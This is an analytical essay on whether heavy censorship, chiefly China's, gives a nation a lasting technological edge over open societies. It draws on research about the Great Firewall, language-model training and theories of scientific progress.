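# Does heavy censorship give a nation a lasting technological advantage over one that protects free expression?

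## What the question means and how it can be tested

Censorship is a state's restriction of what people may say, publish or read, whether enforced by officials or by companies under state orders. People have long argued over how it affects science and industry, and China's rise has made the question more urgent. According to *China*, a country assessment by the American advocacy group Freedom House, internet users there have faced the world's worst conditions for online freedom for over a decade. Over roughly the same period, China became the United States' main competitor in artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers conclude that a state able to censor, monitor and steer the flow of information will win the technological competition. Others argue that innovation depends on open information, so censorship puts a country at a growing disadvantage.

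The dispute mixes the question of whether censorship itself helps or hurts technological progress with the question of whether a country that censors heavily can succeed for other reasons, such as its size, money or engineers. China could lead the world in some technology even if censorship slowed its progress.

### How China censors

In *Service-Level Censorship*, part of a 2025 study of China's internet controls, Batke and Edelson count a deletion on a website as censorship only if the government asked for it, formally or informally, and the company would face real consequences for not complying. A platform that removes advertisements for its rivals is only moderating content, and users who dislike its policy can go to another platform.

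The political scientist Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, sorted China's censorship methods into fear, friction and flooding. Fear is the threat of punishment, which the authorities direct mostly at journalists, activists and others with a large following. Freedom House records that six activists who had organized an opposition party, largely online, received prison sentences of 3 to 12 years. Friction makes information harder, but not impossible, to reach. People in China can reach blocked foreign sites with a virtual private network (VPN), but finding and running one takes time and money. Flooding buries unwelcome information under other content. Roberts and two co-authors estimated that government workers write about 448 million distracting social media posts a year under pseudonyms.

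Roberts argues that friction and flooding act like a tax on information, and that most people don't make the extra effort to get it. In surveys from before 2017, only 3–5% of urban residents used a VPN. Those who evaded the blocks were younger, richer and better educated, and more likely to work for a foreign enterprise. Scientists and engineers are among the people best able to get around the blocks, so the harm to research could be much smaller than the number of blocked sites suggests. There may still be some harm, and Roberts also cites complaints from Chinese scientists that the blocks disrupt their work.

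The best-known source of friction is the Great Firewall, the system that blocks or slows access from China to foreign websites and services. It depends on a handful of state-owned providers that, according to Batke and Edelson's *Network-Level Censorship*, run the gateways through which all international traffic must pass. In 2018 two of them controlled more than 90% of the routes in and out. The crudest method is to load false information onto these gateways, so that routers treat a banned address as unreachable and discard the traffic. Other methods use middleboxes, machines near the border that copy passing traffic and inspect the copies. When a user's computer requests the numerical address of a banned site, a middlebox sends back a false one. This reply has less distance to travel than the real one from abroad, so it arrives first and the computer accepts it. Encrypted connections hide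 the content of a page but usually reveal the name of the site at the start. When a middlebox detects a banned name, it sends both ends a forged instruction to close the connection.

Hoang and Feamster (2024), in *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus*, tested 1.02 billion domains over 20 months. The Firewall's filter for unencrypted traffic blocked about 943,000 registered site names, and its filter for encrypted traffic blocked 55,000. An earlier rule against the Tor Project, which makes anonymity software, also accidentally blocked ventilatorproject.org, and overbroad rules like this one blocked more than 41,000 harmless sites before the operators corrected them. The Firewall also blocks technical resources. Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025), in *A Wall Behind A Wall*, tried 10,000 of the world's most popular domains from inside China in July 2024 and found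 about 479 blocked, including google.com and docker.com, the home of a tool that programmers use to package software.

The Firewall does not inspect traffic that stays within China. Companies do that work instead, which Sun and Zhao describe in *Delegated Censorship* as outsourcing by the state. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) is a translation of the amended law, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Article 49 requires network operators that discover prohibited information to stop its transmission, delete it, keep records and report it. Under Article 69, the most serious failures bring fines of up to RMB 10 million (about $1.5 million) and possibly the loss of an operating license.

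The government does not give companies a full list of what to delete, so they write their own blocklists. According to Batke and Edelson, an official list would excuse a company for anything missing from it, while uncertainty pushes the company to delete anything borderline. Companies also have a commercial reason to limit deletions, since a platform that deletes too much loses users. Compliance takes a lot of labor as well. Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025) traces the growth of a job market for censors and counts more than 1.7 million censorship-related job advertisements posted by companies between 2015 and 2022.

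Software now does the first round of filtering, even in private conversations. In September 2025, live microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the prospect of living to 150. Law (2026) recounts in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that a user of the messaging app WeChat then sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality, but the colleague never received it.

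### Four things that go together in China

WeChat's software had to read that message before it could block it. Reading it was a form of surveillance and blocking it was censorship, and the two can have quite different effects on technology. Surveillance here means the state's collection of data on people. In China, both exist alongside industrial policy and one-party rule. Industrial policy is the use of subsidies, state contracts and trade barriers to build up chosen industries. One-party rule is the Communist Party's monopoly of political power, which shapes courts, universities and companies whether or not anyone is deleting posts.

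All four elements appear in the Cybersecurity Law. Article 3 places cybersecurity work under Party leadership, Article 20 provides for state support for AI research, training data and computing power, Article 26 requires users to register under their real identities, and Article 49 contains the duty to delete. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, give a reason to study such elements separately. In their framework, censorship slows innovation by restricting the flow of information. Surveillance also discourages creative work, but it produces large datasets that a government can give to AI firms. They left open which effect would be larger.

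The success of the whole package is therefore not evidence that censorship helps. Suppose subsidies add three percentage points a year to a country's progress in some technology while censorship takes away one. The country still gains two points, and someone who credits the whole system will recommend censorship along with the subsidies. To judge the effect of censorship, we need to compare the result with what would have happened with the same subsidies and no censors. Batke and Edelson overlook this when they write that Chinese language models perform well enough that any loss of quality from censorship is no longer a concern. Good performance shows that censorship has not crippled the models, but not how good they would have been without it. Likewise, a failure is not necessarily due to censorship. American export controls on advanced chips would hold back a Chinese laboratory even if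 China had no censors.

The Great Firewall keeps out foreign competitors as well as foreign ideas, and Roberts notes that the US Trade Representative labeled it a trade barrier in 2016. If this protection helped Chinese firms grow, censorship contributed to their growth. But a government can also protect its companies with tariffs or licensing, without restricting what people read, so the gain counts in favor of censorship only to the extent that those measures would not have produced it.

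### What counts as a lasting advantage

A country can be ahead in technology in at least three senses. It can reach the technological frontier, the best performance anyone has achieved so far. It can lead in diffusion, the spread of technology into everyday use in factories, hospitals and offices. Or it can turn technology into military strength, which depends as much on training, doctrine and honest reporting from the field as on equipment. A country may have the world's best AI model but few firms that use it, or a second-rate model that its army uses very well. Censorship may affect each of these differently.

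Rankings also depend on the measure used. In publication data from around 2020, Karpa and colleagues found that China had overtaken the United States in the total number of AI papers but was only about level with Germany or the United Kingdom in a selection of leading journals. These counts are old, but anyone comparing nations still has to choose between measuring the quantity of research and its quality.

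"Lasting" needs a definition too. A lasting advantage is a lead that persists or grows because of a standing difference in the rate of progress, whereas a head start is a one-off difference in level. The arithmetic is simple. Imagine, again only as an illustration, that a censoring state begins 15% ahead of an open one but that its technology then improves one percentage point a year more slowly. After t years the ratio between the two is 1.15 × e^(−0.01t), and it falls to 1 when

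t = ln(1.15) / 0.01 ≈ 14 years.

If a censoring country starts with a 15% technological lead, but an open country's technology grows one percentage point faster each year, the open country catches up in about 14 years and is about 15% ahead after 28. If the gap in growth is only a tenth of a point, the original lead takes about 140 years to disappear, which is long enough to count as lasting for most purposes. A study that finds a gain from censorship at one moment therefore leaves the question mostly open until someone also estimates censorship's effect on the growth rate.

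The example leaves out imitation. A country that invents slowly can copy published work, hire people trained abroad and buy equipment, and copying gets easier the further behind it is. A censoring state might therefore stay a steady distance behind, in which case censorship would hold back its technology without widening the gap.

### Where censorship can enter a language model

Much of the recent argument concerns language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Developers build them in two stages. In pre-training, they use a vast body of text to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. In the process, it learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason. In post-training, they shape its behavior with examples of good answers and rewards for answers that graders prefer. Censorship can enter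 at either stage, through text missing from the training data or through training to refuse certain questions. It can also enter after training, through separate filters that check conversations live.

These entry points differ in how deeply they affect the model. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse the methods that developers use to make models safe, filtering the pre-training data takes the most effort but changes what the model knows. The model cannot produce information missing from its training data unless someone supplies it later. Developers may also train models on public text without knowing that it has been filtered. A run-time filter does not change the model. That is why a Chinese chatbot gives more censored answers on a server in China than on a foreign server, as Batke and Edelson observe, though some of the censorship is in the model itself and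 remains wherever it runs. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) discusses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Its developers post-trained it under state constraints. Outsiders have since retrained it on factual answers to the suppressed questions, which reduced the political refusals and preserved the model's reasoning ability. A restriction that outsiders can remove so easily probably did little damage to the model's general ability. Gaps in the pre-training data could do more damage, and they are harder to detect from outside.

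### A comparison of degree

No country leaves speech entirely free. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) gives the United States 73 points out of 100 for internet freedom in the latest Freedom House ratings. By June 2026, 19 American states had passed laws requiring age checks on social media, though lawsuits had paused most of them. Police in Tennessee jailed a man for 37 days over a Facebook meme. A federal law against nonconsensual intimate images requires platforms to remove content, and civil society groups fear abuse of its broad wording. An open society here means a country whose law and practice protect free expression, including criticism of the government, to a high degree. China scored 9 in the 2025 edition, far enough below 73 to make the comparison worthwhile.

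These scores measure censorship only roughly, because the total also reflects surveillance, the price of internet access and physical attacks on users. A study that relates the total to innovation will pick up all of those too. Vesteinsson places Iran and Myanmar beside China among the world's worst environments for internet freedom, and neither Iran nor Myanmar is a leading power in AI. Heavy censorship is therefore plainly not sufficient for technological success. It is harder to tell whether censorship held those two countries back, since both have also suffered war and sanctions.

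### Kinds of evidence

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of censorship is to find a case in which censorship changed and little else did. Researchers look for natural experiments, which are events outside their control that affect one group but not a comparable one, such as Google's exit from China. They often analyze these events by difference-in-differences, subtracting the change over time in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group to remove whatever happened to both. The method fails if the groups were already following different trends. Variation inside one country is especially useful because the ruling party and the national industrial policy stay the same. Wu and colleagues found such variation in Henan, a province whose own firewall at times blocked ten times as many sites as the national one.

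Experiments on training data give even tighter control, since a researcher can train two models that differ only in the text they saw. But showing an effect on a model is far from showing an effect on a nation's technology. Tests of finished Chinese and American models show what the models refuse or get wrong, but their developers also differ in chips, staff and budget. Data on firms can show whether state contracts and government datasets make companies more innovative, but that is evidence more about surveillance and industrial policy than about censorship.

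Armed forces provide a few test cases, each with many causes. Comparisons of national performance measure the outcome people care about, but they mix the effect of censorship with everything else that produced that outcome. Historical and cross-country studies have the same weakness, because states that censored usually differed from their neighbors in wealth, religion or involvement in war. But these studies cover decades and sometimes centuries, which is about how long a difference of one percentage point a year takes to show.

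## Arguments that censorship gives a state an advantage

Writers who expect censoring states to do well in technology usually credit other things those states have, such as huge stores of data, companies protected from competition or little public dissent. Their arguments support censorship only if a state has to censor to get these things. Almost nobody argues that censorship itself makes engineers more inventive.

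### Abundant data

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist, investor and former president of Google China, made the best-known case for a Chinese advantage in *AI Superpowers* (2018). According to a summary in Fortune (2018), Lee believes that AI has moved from an age of discovery, when brilliant researchers mattered most, to an age of implementation, when competent engineers can apply methods that everyone knows. The company with the most data then builds the best product. The book calls China "the new Saudi Arabia" in an age when data is the new oil (quoted in The Wire China). Because China has the most data, Lee argues, Chinese companies should win.

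The data Lee means come from ordinary commerce. Lee told CBS News that people in China ordered takeout 10 times as much as Americans, made 50 times as many mobile payments and ordered 300 times as many shared bicycles. In an interview with the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, Lee said that most Chinese users will trade some privacy for convenience. None of this requires censorship, since a country with as many people, the same payment apps and a free press would produce the same records. Weak privacy protection does make data easier to collect, but that falls under surveillance. Censorship probably reduces the supply of data, because some people are afraid to write posts that could have been used to train models.

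Data are also less interchangeable than oil. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) points out that Netflix's statistical models of its users almost certainly differ from Amazon's, even when both companies study the same people. Records of bicycle rentals can improve a rental service but do little to improve a language model.

Lee also predicted that China could pass the United States in as few as two years, according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*, a notice about a talk on the book. Eight years after the book came out, *The Perfect Dictatorship?* (Bequelin, 2026) still listed AI among the frontier fields that the United States leads. The missed forecast suggests that a lead in consumer data is not enough. It doesn't prove that data are unimportant, because US restrictions on chip exports explain some of the American lead.

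### Central processing

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Harari (2018) describes democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate both at the center. In the 20th century, nobody at the center could process so much information fast enough, which Harari gives as one reason the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States and its economy fell far behind. Machine learning removes this limit, and it works better with more data. Harari argues that a government that ignores privacy and pools its information on a billion people will get much better algorithms than one with partial information on a million. If it also made everyone have their DNA sequenced and hand over their medical records, it would gain an immense advantage in medical research.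 Harari concludes that centralizing information, once a weakness of dictatorships, could become their "decisive advantage."

Harari's comparison between a billion people and a million changes both the size of the country and its level of privacy. A large democracy could also build a national medical database, with legal safeguards and patients' consent. Harari describes compulsory surveillance, which is an argument for censorship only if a government has to silence critics to collect the data. It might have to in an extreme case such as compulsory DNA collection, which a free press would report on and voters might well stop.

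Farrell and his co-authors question whether the central government gets accurate information. Officials whose careers depend on a statistic have a reason to falsify it, and in a censoring state few outsiders can expose them. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. But when a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities punished the doctor who raised the alarm and kept reporting "no new cases" until important political meetings were over. During Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, some officials pushed people out of their village homes and into city apartments to improve the statistics. An algorithm trained on records like these reproduces their errors, and its output then appears to confirm what the leader already believed. Democracies have biased data too, but people whom an algorithm treats unfairly can protest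 in public and have some chance of getting it changed.

In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) later described that essay's bold arguments as "plausibility claims" and pointed to newer quantitative work as better support. The objection is also stronger for data on political opinion than for medical data, because fear changes what people say about their government but not their DNA or X-rays. Harari's medical example therefore still holds, at least while open societies choose not to pool their own records. The idea that a ruler could use AI to learn what the whole population thinks is much harder to defend, because censorship damages the data the ruler would need.

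### Taking data from open countries

A censoring state might get around this problem by using other countries' data. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes data flowing in both directions. Data from democracies help authoritarian governments build AI for repression, while censorship and propaganda shape the text that developers in democracies collect from authoritarian countries, and so influence what their models produce. Yang and Roberts present this as a subject for research. The Journal of Democracy, which published their essay, makes the stronger claim on its page about Yang that autocracies "have the advantage" in the geopolitical contest over AI.

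*Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) argues that a developer anywhere in the world who wants a large amount of Chinese text must take most of it from a censored internet, because more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China. China blocks Wikipedia, and the government-backed alternative, Baidu Baike, has more than 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese-language Wikipedia. Yang reports that ChatGPT praised Mao Zedong more when asked in Chinese than in English. Censors can also collect examples of forbidden speech from uncensored platforms abroad to train software that detects it, since such examples are scarce on a network whose users have learned to avoid them.

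This asymmetry does come from censorship itself, but it mostly helps the state control opinion. Better detection of forbidden posts doesn't help anyone design a chip or a drug. Models built in China also learn from the censored Chinese internet, which probably makes up a larger share of their training data than it does for American models, so any damage from that text should affect them at least as much.

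More generally, a censoring state can avoid some of the harm its own policy does by drawing on text that other countries left uncensored. Farrell calls this a hidden dependency on liberal governments. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a conference abstract by Yang, explains that the dependency exists because more repression leaves less useful information in a country's own data. The benefit lasts only while other countries stay open and let outsiders collect what they publish. Even then, the state's own censorship can cut off access. According to *Position*, the Chinese authorities blocked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, in 2023.

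### Protected markets

Some Chinese officials and journalists credit the Great Firewall with an economic benefit. Batson (2015), in *Can a closed internet be good industrial policy?*, translated an editorial from the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, which called the Firewall a success because China had produced its own internet giants, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Without it, the newspaper argued, "Google China" and "Facebook China" might have dominated the country. The editorial conceded that this effect was possibly unintended. Asked about tighter internet restrictions, Wen Ku, an official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, replied more cautiously that good government policy had allowed some internet companies to grow by 40–50%.

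The argument is that when China's Firewall blocks a foreign service, its users switch to a domestic one, which gives the domestic company data to improve its product and revenue to spend on research, until it is strong enough to compete abroad. A report from Germany's Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung counts 772 million Chinese internet users in 2017, more than the population of Europe, and describes the Firewall as an economic shield around them. American critics of the Firewall accept much of this reasoning. In testimony on Chinese censorship, ITIF, a Washington think tank, argued that every dollar of American exports to China is a dollar that Chinese companies don't earn and that American companies can invest in research.

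Batson thinks the *Global Times* was wrong. Citing Joe Studwell's book *How Asia Works*, Batson argues that successful industrial policies in Asia pushed companies to export, which forced them to match the best foreign firms. A company with a captive market has less reason to improve. Batson also attributes the success of Alibaba and Tencent mainly to their own ideas, because they devised services that suited China and were quite different from those of Google and Facebook.

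China is a hard case for Batson's argument, however. Protection often fails because the domestic market is small and a few well-connected firms can divide it among themselves. China's market was big enough for several companies to compete fiercely behind the Firewall. That makes the benefit more believable for China, but also dependent on China's size. A country of 10 million people that blocked Google would probably end up with a worse search engine.

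Even in China, protection helps domestic companies most when they are young. It can give them a head start, but mature companies learn more from demanding foreign customers and strong rivals. Tariffs or licensing could provide the same protection without censorship.

### Stability and foreign influence

Noah Smith, an economics writer, describes a theory of how censorship could help a state outlast its rivals in *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century* (Noahpinion, 2023), a blog post reprinting his 2020 essay. In this theory, social media make it easier to organize protests and spread the ideas behind them. Large protests can paralyze a government, so competition between great powers may come to depend on which country can withstand domestic unrest longer. A state with many censors and a system like China's Great Firewall would then have the advantage, and AI would make control even easier.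 Smith does not believe the theory, but he does not fully disbelieve it either, and he calls it a warning rather than a prediction.

Others have defended speech control on narrower grounds. *Law profs*, an article on the partisan American news site Campus Reform, quotes the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Andrew Keane Woods, who wrote in *The Atlantic* in 2020 that China had been "largely right" in the debate over freedom and control of the internet. They argued that a mature internet inevitably involves a good deal of monitoring and speech control. Even if they are right, it does not follow that the countries that censor most will lead in technology.

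Smith's theory is also not enough to establish that conclusion, since a country may have a stable government and a stagnant economy. The Soviet Union censored heavily and went decades without a revolution, yet Harari uses it as the main example of a dictatorship that fell behind. Smith, too, mentions that constant surveillance might make a society listless and unproductive.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that AI can deliver the stability in the first place. Their argument rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose that a system scans a million people, that ten of them are real threats to the government, and that it classifies 99% of people correctly. It will catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people. The share of flagged people who are real threats is

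(10 × 0.99) / (10 × 0.99 + 999,990 × 0.01) ≈ 0.1%.

The police can investigate everyone their surveillance software flags and make enemies of many of them, or they can raise the threshold for suspicion and miss some real opponents. Better software reduces errors, but real opponents are so rare that false alarms will still outnumber them. People also adapt by using coded language or leaving their phones at home.

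Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments in this position to swing between tightening and sudden loosening. Their main example is China's response to COVID-19, which included an app that gave each person a color code determining where they could go. In 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them from traveling to a protest. Demonstrations against the lockdowns spread across the country in November, and on December 7 the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of restrictions since the pandemic began. Unpredictable swings like these are bad for companies that have to plan years ahead.

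Repression may also lead rulers to make worse decisions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a mathematical model of dictatorship, describes a cycle in which repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises the stakes of losing power later. The dictator then values loyalty more and competence less when choosing subordinates, which makes serious mistakes more likely.

Despite these objections, censorship may still help keep rulers in power. The Chinese government survived the protests of 2022, and Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognizing known individuals and filtering predictable content. Their arithmetic applies to surveillance that searches for unknown opponents, not to a filter that deletes every mention of a banned name.

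Foreign influence is the part of the argument that depends most directly on censorship. Smith worries that China can influence Americans through TikTok, and Russia through Twitter, while the Firewall keeps most foreign information out of China. An open society cannot copy that defense without becoming less open. This imbalance matters more if online messages easily change people's minds, which Farrell and his co-authors doubt. They note that algorithms have trouble persuading people to choose one product over a nearly identical one, and they expect political beliefs to be harder to change. Foreign meddling could still make a democracy's politics angrier, but it would have to do a lot of damage before it slowed research there.

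### Selective control

Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, offers a more moderate theory in *Autocracy 2.0* (2025). According to Dartmouth's *Smart Authoritarianism* (2025), the book explains how China defied expert predictions by encouraging innovation under authoritarian rule. Lind starts from the "king's dilemma," which the political scientist Samuel Huntington introduced in the 1960s. In this dilemma, a ruler can keep political control or allow the economy to grow, but not both, because the repression and corruption that protect the ruler also stifle growth. In an interview published as *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China* (Hendrix, 2026), Lind argues that China found a third option.

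A "smart authoritarian" government, in Lind's terms, tolerates universities, private media and civil society groups but controls them. It prefers subtle, targeted repression to mass violence. It also pays for infrastructure and scientific education, subsidizes important industries and lets private companies lead in some new ones. China's leaders learned much of this from Singapore. Its longtime leader, Lee Kuan Yew, visited China several times and advised them on which kinds of repression would interfere least with growth.

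AI provides an example of this selectivity. Marianne Lu, a Stanford student, argues in a South China Morning Post opinion article, *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, that censorship constrains only chatbots that the public can use, and that most of the economic and military gains from AI will come from other systems. One Huawei model monitors coal-mining equipment and has cut the workload of the staff who prevent rock bursts by 82%. It does not produce political speech to censor, and China's rules on generative AI do not cover it. Lu adds that regulators softened several of those rules' requirements on training data and accuracy between the April 2023 draft and the final version in July. If Lu is right, the government can censor chatbots strictly without doing much harm to industry. But the engineers who build mining software still need foreign papers and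 programming tools, and the Great Firewall blocks some of those for everyone.

Lind told Hendrix that China's leaders knowingly give up some growth and innovation in exchange for control. Lind does not claim that repression makes a country more innovative. On AI, Lind said that the Chinese government has far more facial recognition data than others but declined to call this an overall authoritarian advantage, saying only that autocracies "don't seem to be disadvantaged." The theory therefore treats censorship as a harm that a clever government can keep small. The subsidies and schools produce the innovation, and an open society can pay for those as well.

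Lind also thinks that China may never overtake the United States but can still be a dangerous rival. According to Bequelin, Lind thinks China has excelled at improving products and production processes but has been weaker at scientific invention. Lind's argument is more about diffusion and military strength than about the technological frontier.

Bequelin, who studies Chinese politics at Yale, accepts that China's success is real but doubts that a single formula explains it. China began exporting cheap goods just as world trade was expanding, and it had a huge domestic market and a large diaspora of entrepreneurs. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong modernized in similar ways under quite different political systems. Bequelin also questions whether "low-intensity repression" fairly describes China, given the United Nations' conclusion that the crackdown in Xinjiang may have amounted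 to crimes against humanity.

It is harder to say whether the balance can last. A Harvard Kennedy School announcement for a talk by Lind describes China and the countries that copy it as far more competitive than many observers expect. But the model depends on rulers who restrain themselves, and no independent court or press can make them do so. Bequelin reports that Lind acknowledges China under Xi is beginning to show the usual problems of autocracies that stifle innovation. Bequelin also points out that a smart authoritarian government needs to know when it can safely loosen control. That requires accurate reports about public opinion, but people who fear punishment hide what they think, which is the same difficulty Harari's all-seeing ruler faces.

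### Practice in filtering

Few people have argued in print that experience with censorship helps companies build better AI. Lu comes closest. Every developer of a language model has to control what it produces, and Chinese technology companies already have years of experience controlling what appears on their search engines and social networks. Many of them hire the contractors they used for their social media platforms to keep their language models within the rules. Lu offers this as a reason to think that censorship will not cripple Chinese AI, a weaker claim than that it will put Chinese AI ahead.

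A stronger version of the argument would be that this practice makes Chinese models more reliable and easier to control, which customers everywhere would value. But the practice is specialized. Teaching a model to avoid a known list of subjects is much easier than teaching it to follow complicated instructions or to admit when it is unsure. According to *Position*, China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of the required refusals concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers in open countries can spend the time this takes on other work.

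Open countries have the more general skills too. *Position* argues that the methods for controlling a model work for any purpose, so training that stops a model from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. Companies in open countries developed several of these methods, including Anthropic's technique of training a model on a written set of principles, and published them for anyone to use. These companies have reason to keep improving the methods because they too have to stop their models from helping people build weapons.

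## Arguments that open information drives innovation

The case for open information starts with two benefits: outsiders can find faults in published work and build on what works. For example, they can do both when a company publishes a method for controlling its AI models. Philosophers and sociologists developed much of this case between the 1940s and the 1960s, with Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union in mind, and economists and psychologists have since added to it. Their arguments give good reason to expect censorship to slow technological progress, but how much depends on what the censors block and whether a country is inventing new technology or copying someone else's.

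### Finding mistakes

Idiolect's blog post *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016) reprints a passage in which the philosopher Karl Popper argues that science becomes objective through rivalry between scientists, not through their individual efforts to be objective. Even if a scientist is completely convinced of a theory, other scientists want to prove it wrong, and they can repeat the experiments and judge for themselves.

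A mistake is more likely to be caught when more people can criticize it. Suppose, for illustration, that each critic has a one in ten chance of spotting a certain mistake. If 20 critics look for it independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If fear keeps half of them quiet, the chance rises to about 35%.

Most criticism in physics or engineering threatens nobody in power, so a government could forbid political dissent and still let engineers argue. But when the government adopts a theory or project as its own, anyone who finds fault with it is criticizing the government. An engineer who thinks a prestigious state chip project is failing has a reason to keep quiet, and the project may waste money for years. Popper wanted the same habit of criticism in politics as in science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he expected it to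 improve society and create political conditions in which science could flourish.

Popper used Sparta as his ancient example of a closed society. It imposed rigid censorship and strictly limited contact with foreigners. Sparta became a dominant military power in Greece but contributed nothing significant to the arts and sciences, which suggests that a state can be strong in war without being inventive. We can't tell how much of this lack of invention was due to censorship, because Sparta also trained its male citizens for little except war and left the farming to an enslaved people.

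### Building on other people's work

Scientists need one another's results to find good ideas, as well as criticism to remove bad ones. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, explained this with a jigsaw puzzle. If ten helpers divide the pieces at random and work in separate rooms, two pieces that fit together will end up in the same room only about one time in ten. If each helper gets a full set of pieces but still works alone, the group will do little better than its best member. The helpers work fastest at a single table, where everyone can see each new piece go in and look for the next one that fits. Scientists do this by reading one another's publications. Without publications, Polanyi argued, each scientist would soon run out of worthwhile problems and progress would stop.

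Scientists also need a reason to publish. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) describes four norms that scientists enforce on one another. They judge a claim by the evidence and not by who made it (universalism). They treat discoveries as common property, which Merton called "communism" in a nonpolitical sense. They answer to their peers for their results, whatever their private motives (disinterestedness), and they withhold judgment until they have examined the evidence (organized skepticism). Secrecy violates the norm of common property. A scientist who discovers a law of nature can't own it and gets only recognition, which depends on publication.

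The Great Firewall limits Chinese researchers' view of other researchers' work, though far less than complete isolation would. They can still see most of it, but getting access to some of it takes longer and costs more.

Polanyi's second argument was that any central authority directing scientists' work would bring progress virtually to a standstill. This is an objection to planning rather than censorship, and it is less convincing. Soviet science did advance under state plans. Polanyi replied that the advances came from original minds who chose their own problems, but if that reply is accepted, no Soviet success could count against his theory. He also set aside research in industrial and government laboratories, which matters a great deal for technology.

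Scientific journals also control what gets published, and Polanyi even called this "censorship." In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving a metal wire far more energy than anyone thought possible. Other physicists could find no fault with the experiments, but they didn't believe the result and ignored it. Polanyi thought they lost nothing by ignoring it, though he accepted that the same habit would sometimes suppress good work. A journal's referees at least know the subject, and they have authority only as fellow scientists. Scientists also give their highest honors to people who overturn accepted views. Max Planck's quantum theory took 11 years to gain final acceptance, and 30 years after that his standing was approaching Newton's. A political censor judges a paper by its effect on the government and has no reason to reward the author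 for being right.

### New combinations

Many inventions combine ideas from separate fields. Karpa and colleagues cite a study of Chinese universities by the education researcher Schulte, who argues that such combinations need a diverse and open academic environment.

If innovation comes from combining ideas, even a small loss of ideas could matter. A country with n ideas has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. If a censor removes 10% of the ideas at random, about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the pairs remain, so the country loses about 19% of its pairs. But censors don't choose at random, and most pairs are useless. For example, a banned political essay is unlikely to help anyone improve a battery design.

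The best evidence Karpa and colleagues offer that openness drives innovation is a natural experiment in genetics, in which less openness led to less innovation and less diverse research. They extend this result to state censorship by analogy. Researchers have since measured losses from censorship more directly, by studying what happened after China blocked Google.

A censor who wants to spare useful ideas has to recognize them. In January 1945, Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC radio program, where someone asked them what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Einstein had published it 40 years earlier, but neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Relativity was also politically unsafe, because Nazi ideologues contrasted a practical "Aryan" science with the abstract science of non-Aryans, as Merton describes.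 The story shows only that some ideas that look useless turn out to be useful, not that the ideas censors dislike are more likely than others to do so.

### When a government blocks discoveries

*Forbidden Fruits* (Bénabou, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2021) presents a mathematical model of a government that deliberately suppresses new knowledge. The paper mainly discusses religion, but it notes that the model also fits other ideologies with political power, such as Communism and Nazism.

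In the model, each generation has some chance, λ, of making a scientific discovery. A discovery that spreads raises productivity by a fraction γ. But a share p of discoveries also contradict the official doctrine and weaken people's faith in it, from a strength of b to a lower strength b′. Believers value their faith, and the government acts for them. It can block the threatening discoveries, but only if it has already paid for a system of censors, which it must do before it knows what the next discovery will be. Where beliefs are very strong, the government pays for the system if

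tax rate needed to fund it ≤ λp[V(b) − (1 + γ)V(b′)],

where V is how well off believers are, before any gain in productivity, with beliefs of a given strength. The right-hand side is the chance of a threatening discovery multiplied by what believers would lose from it, after counting the extra income it brings. A government may therefore censor even though it knows that the country will be poorer as a result.

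Censorship then reduces average productivity growth from λγ per generation to λ(1 − p)γ. Suppose that discoveries would raise productivity by 20% per generation and that a quarter of them are threatening. A country that blocks the threatening ones grows by 15% instead, and after ten generations it is about 35% poorer than it would have been.

In Bénabou and colleagues' model, blocking can end by itself. Harmless discoveries keep making the country more advanced, and they assume that information is harder to contain in a more advanced society. A moderately devout country eventually finds the censors too expensive and gives them up. It then grows as fast as countries that never censored, but never catches up with them. An extremely devout country goes on blocking indefinitely, unless something outside the model weakens its beliefs. In a version with such random shocks, the most repressive state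 has an 80% chance of lasting from one 25-year generation to the next, so it lasts 125 years on average. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured in any real country.

A country can also avoid censorship altogether if its church reinterprets doctrine to fit the new science. When the government expects the church to do this, it doesn't block anything. A ruling party could likewise revise its ideology.

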